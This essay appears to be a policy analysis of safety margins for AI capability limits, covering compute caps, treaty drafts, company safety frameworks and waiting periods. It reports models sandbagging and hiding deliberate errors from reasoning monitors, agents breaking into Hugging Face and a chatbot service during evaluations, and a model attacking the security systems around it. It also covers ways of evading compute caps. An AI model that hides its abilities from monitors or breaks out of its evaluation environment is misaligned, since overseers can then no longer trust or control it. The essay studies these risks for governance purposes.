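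A model that recognises a test may still do its best, so test recognition doesn't add points to a margin on a capability scale. It does weaken the argument that stronger models can have a narrower margin because they behave well in tests.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, makes a model look less capable than it is. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol could also underperform when told to. OpenAI then told both models to avoid detection as well, and used an automated monitor to read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

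The newer model is better at this because it has more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

These results show that a model can hide its ability when asked to. There is much less evidence that models do so unasked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging. This is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic's monitoring works better than OpenAI's, and Anthropic describes the model as one of the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

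If a rule set an 80% limit on OpenAI's multiple-choice test, a model with a true score of 84.8% could stay under it by scoring 68.9%. A margin of 16 percentage points would cover that case, but a model could always do worse by answering at random, so no fixed margin solves the problem. Testers would do better to train a copy of the model to reveal what it can do, or to check its results against measures that are harder to fake. Log-perplexity may be one such measure, since developers calculate it from the base model's probabilities rather than from its answers.

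Ordinary measurement is getting harder as well. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, says the company's assessments of its higher danger levels now rely less on formal tests and more on expert impressions, because the models keep reaching the top scores. If this doubled the measurement error on the index from 3 points to 6, the margin would grow by only about 2 points. The bigger problem is that impressions are harder for outsiders to check, which makes it easier for a company that wants to continue to find a reason to do so.

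### How fast a gap can close

The clearest example of rapid progress comes from AISI's simulated networks. The first, "The Last Ones", is a small, weakly defended company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also solved a simulated industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done.

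AISI spent five months building a much harder test, "Zero Energy", which imitates a research company's network, with encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, five months after Mythos Preview, and broke into Zero Energy in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

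AISI attaches many caveats to the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Most real companies use cloud services that Zero Energy lacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. These caveats limit what the result shows about real companies, but they matter less for judging the pace of change, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and made no progress.

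If a government had chosen the first success on the weak network as its action level and the hardened network as its threshold, it would have had only five months between them. That would have been too late for a government that needed six months to stop development. The margin would still have looked generous beforehand, because AISI's own experts expected the hardened network to hold all year. AISI announced the result only on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity at launch, but a government that waited for independent confirmation would have lost those months before it began to stop development.

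AISI kept raising its forecasts through the year, but they were still too low, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend too. Over a six-month stop, task length would grow 1.7-fold at the first rate and 2.4-fold at the second. If progress on the whole Epoch index outran its forecast in the same proportion, the index would grow by 12 points during the stop instead of 7, and the margin would be 30 points instead of 25.

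### The case for a smaller margin

Overall progress has been steadier than these episodes suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was speeding up its AI research "in line with current trends", and the results of outside tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with that judgment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* adds that the model's score on Anthropic's capability index was on its recent trend. Most of the model's gains on individual tests were small, such as a rise from 47.7% to 49.3% on one set of protein problems.

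If overall progress is this regular, developers can forecast a new model's general score quite well before training it. Someone who favors a smaller margin can argue that the dramatic cases are a biased sample, because people write about the tests that models passed earlier than expected and ignore the many where scores rose as predicted.

The objection is fair, but the calculation already allows for regular progress, since the 7 points for growth assume that the frontier will keep rising by exactly 14 points a year. Evidence of a steady trend is therefore a reason not to raise the 7 points, but it doesn't justify lowering them. The largest part of the margin covers uncertainty about the threshold, which forecasts of the index don't reduce.

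Average progress across fields can also look moderate when one dangerous ability has jumped. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%, though neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Between the same two models, the score on OpenAI's test of predicting how well altered viruses assemble barely changed, from 0.529 to 0.528.

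Predictions also depend on which trend people extend. Mythos 5.1 followed the recent trend, which is steeper than the earlier one because Anthropic's models were already improving about 2.7 times as fast as before by April 2026. OpenAI's pretraining scores were nearly flat for almost three years and then improved sharply in 2026, so a forecast that extended that line in late 2025 would have been badly wrong. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring a sudden run of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics.

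Regular progress could still justify a narrower margin if it gave governments time to prepare. If forecasters can tell a year in advance that models will reach the action level, officials and developers can prepare the halt before it is needed. If that preparation cut the time needed to stop from six months to one, the margin could be almost 6 points narrower. But governments would have to act on a forecast before any model had reached the limit, when companies could truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong.

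## Fixed ceilings on computing power and their margins

Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, but they know in advance how much computing they will use to train it. The strictest way to apply the safe-margin principle is therefore to ban training runs above a set amount of computing. Some proposals would also limit how fast a finished model may run.

The unit of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training takes so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴. Raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computing.

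### Why computing power

The total for a training run is easy to estimate:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds

A developer can calculate this total before starting, so a regulator can refuse permission before the model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computing power as a substitute. Their draft agreement counts the raw number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce the total by using less precise arithmetic.

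Chips are also much easier to control than software, which anyone can copy across a border for almost nothing. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay, compares the chips to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the core processors in AI hardware. Outsiders can already estimate how much computing capacity some developers use, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announces estimates for five of the largest.

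The amount of computing is measured from a true zero, so a safety margin can be expressed as a ratio. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁵ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴, the safety factor is 10. But this factor measures only the amount of computing. Nobody knows how much less dangerous a model becomes when its developer uses a tenth as much.

### From chip register to enforcement

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to implement a ceiling. They measure computing power in H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, and their scheme would work roughly as follows.

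1. Within 120 days, governments find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They bring these chips into declared sites and update a register of them every 90 days.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. If they cannot track a factory's output, it stops making AI chips.
3. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. Nobody may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from specific exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine.
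4. While the chips run, inspectors measure power, heat and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, at least with the algorithms of 2025.
5. Operators switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If a government or company still breaks the rules, the others start with diplomacy and sanctions and may go as far as disrupting the project.

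The 16-chip limit follows from the formula above. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running at half of full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to reach the monitored range at 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000, but that finding a cluster with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

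Aguirre would leave more of the checking to the chips. A remote "governor" would license a small amount of computing at a time, and a model would stop when the licence ran out. Each chip would connect only to other chips on an approved list. The governor could also confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a message, since no signal travels faster than light.

Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already contain what a first version of the remote controls needs. Scher and colleagues are less confident because they expect that owners could exploit security flaws in current chips. They estimate that robust controls are two to five years away and want inspectors with physical access in the meantime. Their assumption is safer for a cap that governments adopt soon. Inspections that proved unnecessary would waste some effort, but without inspectors, nobody would know whether developers were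 keeping to the cap if the remote controls failed.

### Where each proposal puts its margin

Aguirre proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running. About 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach the running limit, and at that speed they would take roughly four months to reach the training limit. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 12 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, assuming chips take two quarters to install. That is enough for about 120 systems at the running limit.

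These caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a limit on computing is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless it is quite low, and he relies on legal liability and licensing for that. The closest thing to a margin is in *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to Keep the Future Human. Developers could avoid the strictest liability by staying at or below a tenth of each cap, or in other ways, such as showing that a system is narrow or passive. For training, that puts the line at 10²⁶ FLOP or lower. Developers have already used up much of that margin. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and about 30 models would be above it by the start of 2027 if the trend continued.

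Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed much lower limits. (Later papers credit Akash Wasil as co-author.) Developers would face no restrictions below 10²¹ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, they would have to show that they were following safety rules, and above 10²⁴ there would be a ban. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, describes the upper limit as "around the size of ChatGPT". The reasons given are that models already matched people on hard exams, that prominent researchers expected AGI within years, and that better algorithms would get more out of the same computing power. The margin is meant to allow for errors in those forecasts as well as progress in algorithms.

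*Taking control* exempts one international laboratory from the cap. This would end the race between companies, but if nobody knows at what point humans would lose control, the laboratory would still need a margin of its own.

Tolga Bilge's treaty would set a fixed ceiling on the computing power used to train AI models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the treaty would let only a joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would let nobody exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory's limit would thus be 250 times the limit for everyone else.

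Scholefield and colleagues' own proposed treaty sets no ceiling on computing power. National AI safety institutes would choose a computing threshold above which they would audit models, and governments would stop a project only if the auditors found its risks unacceptable. The treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory. Any margin would depend on how the auditors treat doubtful results, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

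The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposals became more specific during 2025. In May, Barnett and Scher called for a halt but left open which chips governments would have to monitor. The draft agreement of November would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring above 10²² FLOP, and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues explain that the buffer is needed because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because algorithms will improve both before and after the agreement starts.

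For comparison, Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Proposal | Limit on training (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human, ban | 10²⁷ | 2 times higher |
| Bilge, ban for everyone | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 times lower |
| Bilge, joint laboratory only | 10²³ | 5,000 times lower |
| Miotti, ban | 10²⁴ | 500 times lower |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10²⁴ | 500 times lower |
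| Scholefield and colleagues | No number | – |
| Barnett and Scher | No number | – |

### Caps that the frontier has already passed

Most of these limits were out of date before any government considered adopting them. Miotti's treaty appeared in November 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch AI estimates that training that model took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 22 times the treaty's proposed limit, though it rates the estimate as low-precision. Bilge's upper limit held until 2024, when training used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and about 3.0 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2. The same models also exceeded the 10²⁵ limit that PauseAI, a campaign group, had proposed.

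Scher and colleagues knew their limit was below the frontier. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to meet the agreed limits.

A developer may already have reached Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ without disclosing it, since companies often keep their training computation figures private. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about half that amount. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate developers would have reached the cap about five months after Grok 4's release.

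A cap set below the frontier raises the question of what to do with existing models above it. Miotti's treaty would ban governments and companies from possessing or using them, which would make today's leading models illegal. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, partly because developers have already published the weights of many. That is more practical, but their cap can then only keep a margin from shrinking further. In the earlier example on the Epoch index, the best model was already above the action level, and a ban on new training would leave it there.

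### How a tenfold margin disappears

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that a cap on training compute does not pause progress, because developers keep finding better data and algorithms. The margin calculated earlier for the Epoch index included growth during the six months it took to stop development, but under a fixed compute cap that growth continues indefinitely.

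Scher and colleagues use an estimate, from research published in 2024, that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress may have sped up since then. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁵ FLOP today and governments fix the cap at 10²⁴.

| Months after adoption | FLOP needed for the dangerous model | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ | 10-fold |
| 8 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8-fold |
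| 12 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3-fold |
| 24 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1-fold |
| 25 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | None |

After 25 months, a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking the rule. Aguirre mentions a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, measured on image recognition. At that rate, the margin would last 30 months. If AI helped researchers improve algorithms twice as fast as in the table, the margin would last little more than a year.

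Progress can also come in one step. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would at once reduce a tenfold margin to 1.4-fold, and ordinary progress would use up the rest in less than four months.

Miotti's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was chosen to hold AI at the level of ChatGPT, but by now it would permit models well beyond that. At a threefold gain each year, algorithms have become about 30 times as efficient since November 2023. A developer could now stay within the limit and train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP then, which is more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 Turbo.

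Lowering the cap repeatedly would offset improvements in algorithms, and every proposal with a numerical cap allows for this in some way. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would review the limit at least once a year. Algorithms improve threefold in a year, so the margin needs an extra factor of 3 to cover the time between annual reviews. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would reduce that factor to 1.2. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit when algorithms improve. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the United States or China can veto the change.

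Lowering the cap also means monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips. If the right limit for unregistered clusters is 16 H100s today and falls threefold a year, it would be a single H100 after two and a half years. Eventually the limit would cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### Stopping the research as well

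For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and keep track of where people with the relevant skills work. Scher and colleagues assume that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have these skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs, as a sign of forbidden research.

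Without some such restriction, a cap would leave much of the growth in place. Computing grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which together make 15-fold growth a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply about 40% of that growth, and a cap on training does not directly limit their progress. It might slow that progress indirectly, since companies test new methods in many experiments. But each experiment can be far below the cap, and Aguirre's accounting does not count discarded trial models towards the total for the model that is kept.

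The plan therefore depends on the restriction on research, which is also its weakest part. Computing power is an attractive target for limits because officials can count it, trace it and lock it up. They can't do that with ideas, and a researcher may need very little hardware to discover a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues admit that they dislike the restriction and defend it only as necessary. On the figures above, they are right that a fixed cap would fail without it.

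### Other ways around the count

Training compute is at best a rough guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A cap only has to ensure that nothing *below* it is dangerous, so a large model that turns out ordinary does not undermine it. GPT-5 does pose a problem, because it was about as good as Grok 4 and took less training. A limit set between the two would have allowed GPT-5 while blocking Grok 4.

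Developers deliberately exploit this difference through *distillation*, in which they train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. Aguirre proposes adding the computing used to train the larger model to the smaller one's total. If a company used 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the first model and 3 × 10²⁶ on the second, the second would count as 1.1 × 10²⁷ and break the limit. This works as long as inspectors can tell where the training data came from. Scher and colleagues' draft gives them access to all the data for runs above 10²² FLOP, but so much text is now AI-generated that they may struggle to tell which model wrote it.

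Developers could also spread one training run over many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each just small enough to stay off the register, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together without any loss of speed. They would have cost roughly $50 million in 2025. The draft treats chips that work on the same task as a single cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. Slow connections between sites are currently the main obstacle, which is why the draft bans research into overcoming them. Aguirre's list of approved connections would deal with the problem more directly, if the chips' owners could not disable it.

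Reasoning at run time is harder to limit. Aguirre counts this computing too, but his caps on speed and total computation are so high that they hardly affect it. If GPT-6.2 Astra needs 10¹² operations per token, the 73.1 million tokens it typically took to break into AISI's hardest network would come to about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A system running at the speed cap could do that in less than a second, using less than a ten-millionth of the cap on total computation. At that speed, the system could run a million copies of the model, each producing 100 tokens a second. A much lower speed cap would restrict such teams of copies, but it would also restrict ordinary services with many users unless inspectors could tell the two apart.

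Scher and colleagues mostly do not restrict running AI models. They want to stop training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous to run, so that people can keep using existing models freely. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research substantially. That judgement is probably out of date, given how much AI research models now do. If governments banned large training runs now but left such models running, the models could help find algorithms that weaken the cap. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this kind of checking gets harder as models improve, and might become impossible.

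## Limits that rise as safeguards improve

Governments would have to keep lowering a cap on computing power, because better algorithms get more out of every operation. OpenAI and Anthropic prefer limits that can rise. Developers would pause at each agreed level of capability, show that their safeguards are good enough for stronger models, and then continue to the next level.

Such a rule contains a safety margin if developers must stop well below the threshold and prove their safeguards before going on. If they must stop only once tests show that a model has reached the threshold, even a demanding standard of proof leaves no margin, because the dangerous model already exists.

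### Levels in the company frameworks

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model at the "High" level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

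OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out which level a model has reached. These tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance, and a high score can lead to a closer investigation, such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. A group of OpenAI leaders then recommends what to do, and the company's top management decides. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what users might get out of a model, and it may use a cautious upper estimate if a model seems to be holding back. Both practices work like a buffer, but without a set numerical size.

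OpenAI must also add safeguards when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But it has to halt development only once a model reaches Critical. At High, it adds protections and keeps developing.

Under OpenAI's criteria for self-improvement, the halt could come late. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, the company would build about three generations at the new speed before this test triggered a halt. On the Epoch index, three months at five times the usual 14 points a year would add 17.5 points, most of the 25-point margin in the earlier example. The first test might give an earlier warning, but only once a superhuman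 researcher existed. OpenAI has already rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site.

The 2025 framework does not require a halt for a model that can survive on its own, copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI lists these abilities as a "research category", and its planned response is to make them a tracked category. Yet a limit on the ability to defeat overseers is among those most worth keeping. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

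Google DeepMind starts somewhat earlier. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* relies mainly on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. The company runs early-warning tests and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside review, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement. Starting safeguards early gives the company more time to prepare, but it doesn't limit capability, which can keep growing.

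Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had much the same structure in 2025, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics cited this decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but this is a statement of intent and includes no test for when that point has been reached.

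The most thorough comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so overly strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

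Stelling and colleagues say thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and without that figure nobody can work out how wide a margin should be. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, so outsiders cannot predict whether or when they would stop.

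### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI's rules got their first real test in the summer of 2026. In July the company disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

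On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and continued the rest. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

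In those weeks, OpenAI began requiring automated monitors whenever its stronger models used tools in training or tests. The monitors read the models' reasoning and actions. If they raised the most serious kind of alarm and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, staff were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The company also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while OpenAI reports that Astra never did.

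So the framework made a difference, but it did not provide a margin, because OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical from tests of a model it had already trained. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, 11 days after the warning, that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February, so the gap between the two levels had lasted about six months, as long as the earlier example allowed just for halting development.

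Another pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says TechCrunch linked this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

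These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks during a race. But OpenAI stopped because of incidents and test results, and it decided for itself when to start again.

### Three proposals from November

On 22 November, Pachocki published his proposal for a common limit on AI capabilities. Companies would measure it by log-perplexity and other tests, and could pass it once they reached a milestone in monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone in the essay for OpenAI is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Further limits would follow in the same way.

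Monitoring is a sensible milestone because it gets harder as models improve, so developers cannot expect to pass the test just by building a better model. OpenAI's monitor already misses most of the deliberate errors that GPT-6 Astra is told to hide, so a first limit, if set honestly, might apply now.

Pachocki gives no value for the limit. Setting it at 0.70 would let developers go right up to the range where he expects unknown abilities. Adding the minimum margin of 0.06 suggested earlier would put the limit at about 0.76, where OpenAI already is.

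Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal for OpenAI on 30 November. They called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each successive level. They go further than most company statements in arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, good behaviour in tests can never be enough to justify unlimited capability, which is close to what defenders of a ceiling believe.

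Their limit is relative, however, and can rise as "human capabilities grow". How far it rises depends largely on whether people may use AI when their capabilities are measured. Suppose unaided experts score 100 and the permitted gap is 20 points, so the limit is 120. If experts working with a 120-point model score 115, and that counts as human capability, the limit rises to 135. A 135-point model would then help people score higher still, and the limit would keep rising even if safeguards didn't improve. Altman and Brockman don't say which people they mean. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

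Amodei's essay, published a few hours earlier on the same day, asks for a law. Diario TI lists five elements:

1. Frontier companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models and can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
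4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fifth element could stop developers before they reach the threshold if a regulator blocks a model's training, though the regulator would have to act on a forecast. If the regulator blocks only the release, the model already exists and its developers may have reached the threshold. Amodei would allow both, but he leaves the levels for a qualified agency to set.

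Anthropic had been moving in this direction since June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier framework that would apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold helps determine who must follow the rules, and developers may exceed it, whereas the treaties that would cap computing power would require training to stop at a similar number.

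### What a waiting period does

Amodei has begun to apply some of this at Anthropic. The company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no incident had caused the delay, and it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continue and Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. The company has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

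Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the frontier advances little in six weeks compared with the 25-point safety margin in the earlier example. At 14 points a year, it gains about 1.6 points on the Epoch index in that time. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because of help from AI. At double the trend, the frontier would gain 3.2 points in six weeks.

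Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the rule is meant to work like a control rod in a nuclear reactor, keeping the cycle of AI improving AI from speeding up without human supervision. The waiting period regulates that cycle by limiting how often one model can help build the next.

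At most 365 / (*t* + *w*) such cycles fit in a year, where building a model takes *t* days and the wait lasts *w* days.

| Wait | Building takes 90 days | Building takes 30 days | Building takes almost no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 cycles a year | 12.2 | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.3 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait changes little while models take months to build. The wait Amodei wants the law to require would matter more, especially if AI made building models very fast, as he fears. Even then, it would allow four to six development cycles a year. If each cycle raised the Epoch record by 5 points, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, the record would rise 20 to 30 points a year, up from 14 now. Developers could also keep working with older models during each wait.

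Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI reached a similar view without doing the arithmetic. He told TechCrunch, as quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". That is fair as a description of the waiting period alone, but a little too strong for the whole plan, since the fifth element could stop progress altogether if regulators chose strict levels.

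### How far this is from a ceiling below AGI

All three proposals would eventually permit AI that far surpasses people, so they serve a different purpose from a ceiling below AGI. They also leave open most of what a ceiling has to specify. The table compares them with the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would cap computing power.

| Rule | First limit | Who checks | If a developer breaks it |
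|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Not yet chosen | Not specified | Not specified |
| Altman and Brockman | Not yet chosen | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei | An agency would choose it | Agencies or licensed testers | Regulators can block the model |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

OpenAI's proposals have the largest gaps. Diario TI says the two companies differ on who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories and Anthropic relies on the law. Amodei's plan is therefore the more serious one, but it could be strict or ineffective, depending on levels that nobody has set.

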